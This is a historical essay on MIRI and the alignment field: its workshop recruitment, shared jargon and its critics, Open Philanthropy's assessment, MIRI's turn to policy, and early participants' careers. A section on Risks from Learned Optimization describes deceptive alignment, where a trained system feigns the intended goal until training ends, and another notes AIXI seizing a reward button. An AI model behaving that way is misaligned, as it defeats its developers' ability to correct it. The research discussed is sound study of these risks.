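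The follow-up would have to last at least a year or two. Soares observed that many people who eventually find MIRI's outlook compelling think it weird, silly or wrong at first, and change their minds only after it has been "slowly rubbing off on them" for months or years. He advised readers who expected to change their minds this way to start early, provided they thought it would be because MIRI was right and not "because we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". Surveys could show that people had changed their minds, but not whether it was because MIRI was right or because they had been tricked.

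A single AIRCS workshop was too small to reveal much, since a shift of 5 percentage points among 15 participants is less than one person. Nine workshops a year would provide about 135 places, which might be enough to detect a large effect if the organizers kept consistent records. They did collect some of the necessary data. MIRI had interviewed Arthur about his views beforehand and had his feedback form from the last day, and he was unconvinced both times.

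### The case for filtering

The organizers of these programmes had good reasons to be selective. An AIRCS workshop took several days of MIRI researchers' time, and participants benefited most when they could talk to the staff individually. Anyone admitted with no interest in AI risk took a place that could have gone to a future researcher. One reviewer of AI safety organizations thought the workshops seemed very valuable as a way into the field for technically talented people, whom he saw as one of its main shortages.

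Fit also mattered after hiring. MIRI's researchers were working on questions that most outsiders considered of academic interest at best, and they had few practical results by which to judge their progress. Someone who didn't see the point of the work would have been unhappy and probably unproductive. Soares said MIRI used to need people whose research taste was extremely close to its own, because it only knew how to speed up its work with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. By 2018 he thought it could relax this requirement somewhat, since the new projects gave people a clearer idea of what to do next, but he still wanted hires whose taste was fairly close.

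The same reasoning applied later, when alignment had many more applicants. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety* describes employers with "the luxury of hiring candidates who can contribute almost immediately", whereas companies in other industries expect to spend a couple of months training new staff. Its author thought this was bad and hoped more organizations would start up to use the talent. Selecting people who are already prepared saves each employer time, but it relies on someone else to prepare them.

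Filtering for agreement is harder to defend than filtering for ability or preparation, because a research group needs people who will notice its mistakes. In the discussion below Soares's reply to Taylor, one commenter argued that an organization devoted to convincing the world that alignment is extremely difficult will tend not to hire people who keep asking "Why can't we do it this way?", even though they may be the most useful people to have. Another commenter objected that MIRI was a research organization and had said almost nothing in public for four years. It is also unclear how often MIRI turned anyone away for asking such questions. Soares had said in 2018 that MIRI intended to fund, or help find funding for, good and truly new ideas in alignment from people who did not share its agenda. But MIRI would still have had to recognize such ideas, which may have been difficult for people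 who had chosen one another partly for similar taste.

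## From 2018: Shared vocabulary and its critics

The vocabulary a group teaches its members can also keep them thinking alike. Someone who has learned to describe AI in terms of agents, utility functions and decision problems may find it hard to take seriously a question that doesn't fit those terms, even if nobody screened them for agreement. From 2018, MIRI offered newcomers two new introductions to its way of thinking, and critics inside the alignment community began to argue that MIRI's language was misleading people.

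### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain MIRI's theoretical problems through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and can hold entirely in his mind. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant first released the work in 2018, with a hand-drawn version that was much easier to follow than the technical agenda.

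Existing theory describes Alexei well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so it cannot be part of any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear theory of Emmy and divided the search into four parts.

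Decision theory comes first. Emmy's choice is one more fact about the world, which brings back the problem of saying what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do. Suppose a program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. This looks foolproof, but a program that searches for long enough will take the $5:

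1. Let *P* be the statement "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing".
2. If *P* is provable, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. *P* is then true. Its first half is correct, and its second half counts as true in logic because the program never takes the $10.
4. The program can prove all this, so it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove *P*, and it takes the $5.

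Giving the program some doubt about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that disaster would follow.

The second part, embedded world-models, concerns how an agent can understand a world too big to fit in its head. Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some out, so it can go badly wrong if the true world was never on the list. The agent's own presence also makes this harder, because its predictions can change what it does and so turn out to be wrong.

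Robust delegation is the problem of making a more intelligent successor that still pursues one's goals. One difficulty is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. A partial remedy is to optimize less. Suppose that, across a trusted set of ordinary actions, a score overstates their true value by at most *c* on average. An agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *f* of them can expect an overstatement of at most *c*/*f*, even if all the error is concentrated among the high scorers. If *c* is 0.01 points, this limit is 0.1 points when choosing from the top 10% and 1 point when choosing from the top 1%. However, nobody knows how to choose the trusted set or estimate *c*.

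The last part, subsystem alignment, is about conflict inside an agent. A system that searches through many possible solutions may find one that itself pursues a goal, which may differ from the system's. For example, evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

### An old problem under a new heading

The 2014 agenda listed Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a successor whose actions one can't predict, under reliability. Demski and Garrabrant's new arrangement placed it under robust delegation, together with corrigibility, previously under error tolerance, and value learning, previously under value specification. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) treats three situations as forms of one problem: a human building an AI system, an agent relying on its future self, and an AI system building a smarter successor.

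This made it easier to see why a theorem about self-trust might matter to people. But it also encouraged readers to assume that a person's relationship with an AI system resembles an agent's relationship with its successor. A researcher who expects people to keep AI safe by testing and monitoring it could reasonably doubt that the resemblance is close enough to be useful.

Demski and Garrabrant call their work largely a "refactoring" of the older agenda, a programmer's word for reorganizing code without changing what it does. They changed the motivation more than the problems. Soares and Fallenstein had presented the problems as worth understanding in order to align AI, whereas Demski and Garrabrant present them as pieces of "a central mystery about how the universe works". They think curiosity makes researchers more willing to recheck their assumptions. They still believe that AI developers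 working with confused concepts would be in a bad position, but they don't enter the debate over whether developers need these particular insights. A newcomer who started with their work could therefore become fascinated by the problems before hearing much of the safety argument, as some LessWrong readers had, and would then have less reason to stop if that argument turned out to be weak.

### The Field Guide

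The second introduction, MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, was for people running MIRIx groups. In March 2019 MIRI recommended both introductions in a note added to Soares's reading list, and in June 2022 the note still listed the Field Guide first among the places to start.

The Field Guide opens with a section on decision theory. MIRI tells readers that dozens or even hundreds of people like them will probably reason the same way about whether to keep reading. It advises them to ask which policy would do the most good if everyone like them followed it. The same reasoning leads identical programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

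A stranger could follow the advice, because it resembles the familiar question "What if everybody did that?" But MIRI doesn't explain why readers should regard their choices as linked to those of people they will never meet, and many decision theorists would say they shouldn't. Readers who don't know the argument for that link will see the opening as only an odd moral appeal. MIRI also assumes readers know expressions such as "nerd-sniped" (distracted by an irresistible puzzle) and "double illusion of transparency" (two people each wrongly thinking they have understood the other).

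Most of the practical advice needs no such background. A founder should try doing research with one or two others before inviting three to six more. The group should elect a president, find a room with whiteboards and spend properly on food. At a typical meeting, members list things that confuse them, split up to discuss a few of these for 45 minutes, and report back. Two people should do most of the talking in any conversation. A "transmitter" tries to express a half-formed idea, and a "receiver" helps express it, criticizing it only once it is clear. MIRI hoped for "a field full of explorers, not exploiters", so it wanted groups to spend fewer than half their meetings on existing material.

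The advice on membership could work against that hope. MIRI recommends setting high standards and letting organizers turn people away without explanation. It suggests giving newcomers small tasks that grow with their status, like belts in a martial arts academy. It also advises groups to add people one or two at a time, so they have time to absorb the culture, and to make the group's character obvious enough that unsuitable people leave on their own. These are sensible ways to protect a small group, but they also make members likely to adopt the founders' sense of what counts as a good question.

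### How words could hold a field in place

Technical terms often carry assumptions. Once people call a system an agent, it seems natural to ask what its goals are and what it would do to achieve them. Someone who thinks the system has no stable goals must first object to the word, which can look pedantic.

Terms also make some questions much quicker to ask than others. A reader of MIRI's papers can ask "Does this agent tile?", while an outsider would need a paragraph about self-modification and trust to ask the same thing, and might never think of it. A group that has short names for its own problems but not for its rivals' will probably discuss its own more.

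Fluency also shows who belongs. MIRI, for example, asked applicants to its 2019 summer programme to explain embedded agency. Finally, a separate vocabulary makes outside work harder to use. A statistician may have proved something relevant to logical uncertainty without knowing that MIRI's researchers would want it, and those researchers may not know what to search for.

This is lock-in only if people keep using the terms mainly because they and their colleagues have already put in the effort to learn them.

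### Jargon in other sciences

Researchers have measured some of these effects in other fields. In *Words as Gatekeepers* (2022), Lucy and colleagues searched more than 12 million English abstracts from 300 fields for words characteristic of a single field and words that a field uses in a distinctive sense. (In agent foundations, "mesa-optimizer" would be an example of the first and "agent" of the second.) They then used regressions to relate jargon to two measures of a paper's success. According to *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023), they found that papers with more discipline-specific terms had fewer citations across disciplines. The 2023 paper also cites a 2021 study by Martínez and Mammola, who found that papers with more jargon generally had fewer citations overall.

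In *Finding Cultural Holes*, Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014) used the full text of papers in the JSTOR archive to estimate how efficiently one field could communicate with another. They identified fields from citation patterns and counted the phrases each field used. As an invented example, suppose a field uses four phrases with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The most efficient code gives them labels of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for an average of 1.75 bits. A reader from a field with the opposite habits uses labels of 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits for the same phrases, which raises the average to 2.625 bits and makes communication two-thirds as efficient.

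In the study's abstract, which the Santa Fe Institute reproduces, the researchers report that efficiency fell as fields became more distant in the citation network, at a rate that depended on the field. They describe ecology as "balkanized by jargon" and the social sciences as relatively integrated. A large body of research can therefore split into groups that find one another's work hard to read.

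These findings make it plausible that MIRI's vocabulary put off outsiders, but they can't show how much. Papers on narrow topics tend to use more jargon and interest fewer people, so jargon may not be the reason they are cited less. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* also reports that following half of the usual advice for abstracts, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations. Much agent foundations research appeared on forums, where citations are a poor measure of influence. These studies are also about whether outsiders enter a field, while lock-in depends equally on whether insiders can leave.

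### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned an assumption he saw behind the vocabulary. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. In his main example, a realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation. Fitness is essential to understanding life, but no simple equation expresses it in terms of an organism's more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

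Ngo thought this mindset made several other ideas seem natural, such as that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. He recalled a friend saying that accepting contradictory moral intuitions was like accepting an intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. He said selection effects in the rationality community favoured realism, even though realism doesn't follow from the belief that people should be more rational. He didn't claim that realism was false.

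Some commenters challenged the example. One pointed out that biologists routinely study fitness mathematically, as the expected number of descendants. Another commenter, who had once believed in a simple theory of intelligence, now agreed with Ngo and gave matrix multiplication as a reason. The simple method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Methods that take about *n*^2.8 and *n*^2.4 steps are faster for large matrices but progressively more complicated, so better algorithms aren't always simpler. His opponent replied that the simple method is good enough for anyone who only needs the number of steps to stay manageable as the matrices grow.

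Demski thought Ngo had misidentified the disagreement, and said that becoming strongly anti-realist would not much change his view of MIRI's research. Another researcher then listed three things that MIRI seemed to believe: that it could learn more about ideal agents, that this would help people build AI they understood better, and that it would happen in time to matter. Demski agreed with the first, somewhat agreed with the second and disagreed with the third. His position was closest to the view that present methods were so likely to fail that even an improbable alternative was worth pursuing. Deciding whether intelligence is like momentum would not settle whether that view is right. The wiki page has "something like" in its title because people don't agree on what the disagreement is.

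Ngo later said he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something very close to the view he had criticized. More recently, he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning roughly that the same principles apply to a mind, a company and a country. He thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical alignment research. His change of mind is some evidence against the view that people accept the framing because they haven't examined it, since he had described the assumption carefully before he adopted something like it. But he stayed in the same community throughout, so its influence may explain some of the change.

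### The word "reward"

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who began posting on LessWrong in 2018, made a broader complaint in *Dreams of AI alignment* (February 2024). He borrowed it from an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. If a programmer calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", people may believe that it understands something. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed this.

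Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agent", "utility", "optimization pressure" and "mesa objective", but "reward" illustrates his point best. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses a number called the reward to adjust a system's behaviour. The name suggests that the trained system wants a high number. AIXI is defined to choose actions that maximize reward, so Demski and Garrabrant can infer that it would try to seize control of a reward button. But a trained neural network might have learned to want something else, or nothing. Applying the conclusion about AIXI to such a network requires a further argument, and using the word "reward" in both cases makes it easy to forget that this argument is missing.

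Turner estimated that such "word games" had wasted about 3,000 hours of his time, or about a year and a half of full-time work. He added that much of the case for expecting AI accidents depended on these word games.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, agreed that many terms were suggestive but rejected that last claim. He asked whether Ajeya Cotra's argument about how AI trained by reinforcement might turn against people really depended on word games. Turner thought it largely did, because without the word "reward" it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals that the AI might acquire. Greenblatt disagreed and proposed a test, which was to replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". He said the argument was just as strong after the change. The test is useful because anyone can apply it to one argument at a time.

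In the replies to *Dreams of AI alignment*, one reader suggested asking for a typical example whenever somebody uses a vague term. If someone says that unbounded optimization leads to takeover, their example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A sceptic can then ask whether anything like current AI would want shoes in that sense. Another reader worried that Turner's longer replacement phrases would make people think they understood agency when they didn't. Turner's substitute for "optimal" still mentioned expected utility and beliefs, which nobody knows how to identify reliably in a machine.

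A researcher who broadly agreed with Turner had seen these confusions mostly among fellows and other junior people, and much less among senior researchers. He suspected that recruitment was partly to blame, because very junior people were recruiting even more junior ones and had little time to explain anything except by analogy. If he was right, people entering the field this way were learning a cruder version of the vocabulary than experienced researchers used.

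Turner later put a revised version, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, on his website. He adds "reasoning" models and "hallucination" to the list, and groups them with "training", "learning" and "discount rate" as terms to beware of in machine learning more broadly. He leaves out the claim about the case for AI accidents, without saying whether he has abandoned it, but still blames bad habits for years of unclear thinking in the alignment community.

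### What shared terms made possible

Fields without a common vocabulary also have problems. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* examined 2006 health literature on "knowledge translation", the effort to get research findings into practice. Fewer than half of the terms for the subject appeared in articles about it, and only a few appeared there more often than elsewhere. That makes earlier work difficult to find, let alone build on.

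In agent foundations, a shared name could link problems that look unrelated. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always does so, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. They say this is equivalent to Vladimir Nesov's 2009 counterfactual mugging, so a stranger who knows Nesov's puzzle can apply nine years of discussion to the card game.

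People also changed terms when they found better ones. Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons" in 2015, but by 2019 researchers had a more neutral name for much the same idea, "mesa-optimizers". One reader who posted as "mesaoptimizer" told Turner that he no longer endorsed that term as a way of thinking about alignment either. Demski and Garrabrant, both MIRI researchers, also borrowed "principal-agent problem" and "Goodhart's law" from economics. They explained Vingean reflection using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell had discussed at MIRI's 2016 colloquium.

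The word "alignment" spread furthest. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented the term to name the hard technical problem of making an AI system whose goals match one's own closely enough that one can safely delegate to it. People working on AI safety now use it in several ways, which causes important confusions. Newcomers face the opposite difficulty from the one Turner described, because they can join a field called alignment without learning which problem the name originally meant.

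## 2016–2026: Whether the field, the agenda and the recruits changed course

Existing counts suggest that alignment research did not stay concentrated in agent foundations after other approaches became available, although nobody has counted papers or people by the same rules throughout. This is evidence against the view that selective admission or a shared vocabulary trapped the whole field there.

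The best early figures cover only MIRI. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, reviewed its work by problem in Malo (2016). Leaving out unpublished results and papers on other subjects, his review lists 17 papers that MIRI's researchers and associates published in 2015 or wrote up later from that year's research:

| Part of the agenda | Papers |
|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and realistic world-models | 8 |
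| Decision theory | 2 |
| Vingean reflection | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 |
| Value specification | 2 |

Twelve of the 17 papers (71%) were on the reliability topics. This shows what one small institute, MIRI, chose to study. Its core research team grew from three people to six that year.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers in technical AI safety in 2025, about twice an estimate of 300 for 2022. It lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten researchers and gives 2024 as the year it closed. MIRI still exists, so the date presumably refers to its technical research. Even if all ten had still been at work in 2025, they would have made up less than 2% of the total, though that figure leaves out people who work on agent foundations elsewhere.

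For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the editors went through every alignment paper they found on the main preprint server, all the posts on the AI Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, but spent only about two hours on each entry. Under evaluations, the review lists 34 papers on testing what AI systems can do and another 13 on testing how well they act on their own. The first group alone is twice the size of MIRI's list for 2015. The two lists don't show a trend, since one covers an institute and the other a field, but they do show how small MIRI's 2015 output would look today.

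Some of MIRI's old concerns lasted better than its methods. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists, on its page about "orthodox" problems, 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address corrigibility. Both problems were in the parts of the 2014 agenda that MIRI had written less about. Researchers can work on either one by training neural networks, without learning provability logic.

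### A funder's doubts

MIRI's response to Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, is the best test of whether the field's oldest group ignored every objection. Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's research in 2016 in connection with a grant. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the funder's own technical advisers gave their views on five papers about highly reliable agent designs. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that this research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, but some of its advisers thought a version of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if researchers pursued it well.

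The reviewers seem to have understood the papers. Some thought one of them, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was novel and impressive, though a reviewer could think that and still doubt that it would make a real AI system safer. As Malo explains, Fallenstein and Kumar used machine-checked proofs to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems, each of which trusts the next, provided that none of them can keep delegating the same task for ever. This partially solved both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

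Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out his own view of MIRI's research in 2017. He had attended two MIRI workshops in 2013, when he was at Oxford. He agreed that causal decision theory and AIXI were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some mistakes in an advanced system's design would be catastrophic. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a stronger case for the research than the one he ended up using.

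That case was close to the one in MIRI's own agenda, which was that designers without a satisfying theory of reasoning will probably make many mistakes, and that even minor ones could be disastrous if nobody can intervene once the system is powerful enough.

Dewey thought there was about a 25% chance that the theory would describe the systems people actually built. He could find no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him it was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that.

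He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work, even among those who thought carefully about long-term risk. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on value specification and corrigibility, so a general dislike of MIRI or its style could not easily explain their lack of interest in logical uncertainty.

Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research. He halved this to 10% because he expected other research to make the theory unnecessary.

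The alternative Dewey had in mind came mostly from Paul Christiano. Researchers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, instead of working out the rules of good reasoning in advance. Even a system with only a vague idea of its user's wishes could tell that the user would not approve of being killed, and would know to ask when it was unsure. Christiano compared the right behaviour to the centre of a huge crater, because a system that landed anywhere in the crater would accept correction and move towards the centre. Dewey admitted that his arguments for this approach were loose, and that it might fail for systems much more capable than people.

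He raised an objection to one of his own arguments from expert opinion. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed poor communication for the fact that few philosophers had taken it up. The same could be true of AI researchers. He answered that a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory had vouched for it, whereas he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who would vouch for the rest.

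Despite all this, Dewey wanted funders to keep the research going at about its existing size. He thought a 10% chance of helping significantly with such a large problem was worth some money, and that few others were likely to pay for it. But he was ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand, partly because the research did little to bring machine-learning experts into the field. Such doubts about adding researchers are harder to answer than a claim that the whole subject is worthless.

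### MIRI's reply

Soares answered publicly that Dewey's summary of the case was decent, but he shifted the emphasis to early design choices that look minor and prove very hard to undo. His example was the C programming language, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Its designers made that choice in the early 1970s, and it was still causing security holes decades later. He didn't think every small bug would be fatal or that the code had to be proved safe.

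Soares thought AIXI's limited influence proved little, because Hutter had combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought probability theory was a better precedent because it had helped people see why some learning methods work, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful.

Dewey asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. In reply, a defender of MIRI's position listed several, such as a system whose goal matches the intended one while it is weak but diverges from it as the system becomes more capable. No particular theorem corresponded to a particular accident, because the theory was supposed to help with many failures at once by making the first advanced systems easier to understand. Basic science often works this way, but it also means that a critic would struggle to name an observation that should persuade MIRI to stop. A research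 group most needs another way to notice its mistakes when such observations are hard to name.

The field could change course on individual results. Malo reports that Garrabrant proposed a conjecture at a 2015 workshop about using the length of proofs to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently. Somebody revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. MIRI then rejected several approaches of this kind. But Eisenstat accepted that the underlying question was worth answering, which Dewey doubted.

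### Why MIRI changed direction

MIRI changed its plans several times after 2015. The first change, in 2016, looked most like what its critics wanted. MIRI adopted a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, led by Jessica Taylor, through which it planned to give more attention to error tolerance and value specification. According to Malo, MIRI had made less progress than it expected on error tolerance in 2015, and had treated value specification as a low priority. It also made a concession by renaming its original agenda, previously called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, to make clear that agent foundations was only one possible approach.

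MIRI held four workshops on machine learning and AI safety between August 2016 and April 2017. Participants worked on questions such as how to make a system learn a cautious version of a concept, so that it doesn't count strange borderline cases as examples. According to Issawiki, a secondary source, MIRI cancelled this agenda when Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left. The rosters are consistent with this, since both worked for MIRI at the time of the April workshop and Taylor was independent by November. If the wiki is right, the agenda ended because too few people at MIRI wanted to continue it, not because of a failed experiment or a lost argument.

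The second change was the engineering-heavy research that MIRI kept mostly private. It began in 2017, the year of Dewey's assessment, but Soares presented it as another way of becoming less confused about alignment, so MIRI had not adopted Dewey's view. In December 2020 he wrote that the research had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The AIRCS workshops had stopped by then, and the summer fellowship did not run in 2020 because of the pandemic.

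After two more years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon, by then its chief executive, said MIRI changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At a forum in the US Senate, for example, the majority leader had opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

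GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some at MIRI expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. They now thought developers might need few new ideas to build a system capable of destroying the world. This is close to the premise of prosaic alignment, which MIRI had long considered an unsafe bet. Christiano saw it as a reason to study the developers' methods, but MIRI concluded that the developers should be stopped.

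Internal failure therefore best explains why MIRI abandoned its engineering push, and a combination of pessimism and new political opportunities best explains its move to policy. Neither change shows that MIRI accepted its critics' recommendations. But MIRI publicly admitted that its main research programme had failed, which an organization unable to change course would have found much harder to do. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research, and often suggested that researchers and engineers apply to Redwood if they didn't obviously fit MIRI's own unusual projects.

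One member of MIRI's staff thought the change went too far and published a dissent alongside the announcement. It argued that research was still MIRI's greatest advantage in the longer run and that its theorists could help regulators write safety standards. A reader wondered whether people MIRI had selected for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could now do policy work.

MIRI dealt with it partly by recruiting different people. In December 2025 its technical governance team invited applications for an eight-week fellowship in 2026, in which fellows would spend a week choosing a project and seven weeks working on it. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) says that one of the main goals was to find full-time staff. Ten years after its first summer fellowship, MIRI was again using one to find employees, but it was no longer looking for logicians.

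### A machine-learning paper from a summer fellowship

At least one group of fellows changed direction much faster than MIRI did. Evan Hubinger was a student at Harvey Mudd College who had designed a programming language, read many of the Sequences and run the college's effective altruism club. He met people from MIRI at a conference, and they invited him to do a programming internship. During the internship, he attended the 2018 summer fellowship.

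In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe*, Hubinger recalls hearing people at the fellowship talk about "optimization daemons", Yudkowsky's name for unwanted goal-seeking processes that arise inside a larger one. He and some other fellows began to investigate the problem, and their work became *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In a separate interview, Michael remembers attending a conference with one of those fellows, Vladimir Mikulik, just after the fellowship, when the group was already writing the paper. Hubinger confirmed that he had worked on it at the fellowship with Mikulik and others.

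Their posts for the fellowship's writing day suggest how recent the interest was. In Pace's list, Hubinger wrote about type theory, Mikulik about an idealized method of prediction, and Joar Skalse about two agents with the same source code and different goals. All three subjects would have suited a MIRI workshop on logic. They released a paper about neural networks eleven months later, in June 2019.

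Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger told Filan (2021) that "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the new optimizer is one level below the training process. The goal that people train for may be a bad one, which is a failure of outer alignment, or the system may learn a different goal, which is a failure of inner alignment.

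Hubinger's favourite example is a system that learns to solve mazes. If all the training mazes are small and have a green arrow at the exit, a system that has learned to head for the exit will behave identically to one that has learned to head for the arrow, so no training score can distinguish them. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the first system will go to the exit, while the second will navigate just as skilfully to the arrow. Predicting which system training will produce requires knowing what sort of program the training process tends to favour when several score equally well.

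More training may not help if the system understands its situation. A system that wants the arrow could realize that its developers will change its goal if it goes to the arrow. It would then have a reason to go to the exit until training ended and pursue the arrow afterwards. Hubinger and his co-authors call this deceptive alignment.

Hubinger thought such pretending might be common, since a system with almost any goal would have the same reason to do it, while only a few goals are the right ones. Filan doubted the first step. Training adjusts a system according to what it has just done, so he asked why the system would come to care about what happens after the adjustment. Hubinger replied that a system trained to collect red things would probably want the red things in later episodes too, once it learned that those episodes existed. To ignore them, it would need an extra rule that training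 had given it no reason to learn. He called his argument hand-wavy and the question wide open.

The paper contained no experiments and very little mathematics. In 2021, Hubinger told Filan that he was fairly confident that trained systems would carry out some kind of search, and less sure that they would have coherent goals. There were no good examples of deceptive alignment yet, but he guessed that most of the existential risk from AI came from failures of inner alignment, chiefly deception.

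Both sides of the older dispute contributed to the paper. Garrabrant, one of MIRI's leading theorists, was the fifth author, and Hubinger and colleagues thank both Christiano and Demski. Hubinger later interned with Christiano at OpenAI, then returned to MIRI as a full-time researcher. He told the Future of Life Institute that he took the prosaic view, unlike many of his MIRI colleagues. They agreed with him that inner alignment was the main obstacle to making current methods safe, but disagreed about whether anyone could overcome it without a different kind of AI.

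The fellowship had taught its participants to look for agents with goals, and they began looking for them in machine learning. Critics of MIRI's vocabulary could say this carried the old assumptions into a new field. But it also turned a vague worry about daemons into questions that people who train neural networks could investigate without accepting the agent-foundations framing.

### Fourteen careers

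Hubinger's case is well known because he succeeded, so it can't show what usually happened. A complete workshop roster is a fairer sample. The table below lists everyone at MIRI's April 2013 workshop, the first with more than four participants, except Yudkowsky. For comparison, it adds the three people who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, are named in the 2018 writing-day list and were not already working on MIRI's theory. These three shouldn't count towards any proportions, because they were chosen for having written a successful paper.

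The affiliations come mostly from MIRI's rosters, and the early problems from workshop results, papers and writing-day posts. For Dewey, Steinhardt and Yuan, the early problem is the general subject of a workshop they attended.

| Entrant | Channel | Early problem | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 2013 workshop | Corrigibility | Paid MIRI research associate; co-wrote a 2016 paper on safely interrupting AI systems |
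| Mihály Bárász | 2013 workshop | Truth and probability in logic | At Google; in 2016 still planned to join MIRI |
| Paul Christiano | 2013 workshop | Truth and probability in logic | Prosaic alignment at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center; joined a US government AI standards body |
| Andrew Critch | 2013 workshop | Cooperation between programs with limited computing power | MIRI researcher from 2015; at UC Berkeley by November 2017 |
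| Daniel Dewey | 2013 workshop | Self-trust in logical systems | Led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy |
| Benja Fallenstein | 2013 workshop | The Löbian obstacle | MIRI researcher, still there in November 2016 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | 2013 workshop | Truth and probability in logic | At Google; attended MIRI's machine-learning workshops in 2016 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 2013 workshop | Cooperation through Löb's theorem | MIRI researcher from 2015, including on machine learning; later left |
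| Jacob Steinhardt | 2013 workshop | Self-trust in logical systems | On no later MIRI roster |
| Jessica Taylor | 2013 workshop | Agents reasoning about equally powerful agents | MIRI researcher from 2015; led its machine-learning agenda; independent by November 2017 |
| Qiaochu Yuan | 2013 workshop | Self-trust in logical systems | On no MIRI roster after May 2014 |
| Evan Hubinger | 2018 fellowship | Type theory | Inner alignment at OpenAI and MIRI |
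| Vladimir Mikulik | 2018 fellowship | Idealized prediction | How trained systems keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal |
| Joar Skalse | 2018 fellowship | Agents with the same code and different goals | Which solutions neural networks tend to learn |

Of the 11 workshop participants, four became researchers at MIRI, and at least three of those four later left. Attending a MIRI workshop did not commit a person to MIRI's view of the problem. Christiano never joined the research staff and became the best-known advocate of a rival approach, and Dewey became one of MIRI's most careful critics.

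Leaving doesn't seem to have cut people off either. In November 2017 MIRI held a workshop on how its agenda related to Christiano's. Christiano, Critch and Taylor attended, though none of them worked for MIRI at the time. But most of the 2013 group had other options from the start, since they came from universities such as Stanford and Oxford or from Google. Someone who had left college and moved to Berkeley to work on decision theory could have found it much harder to leave.

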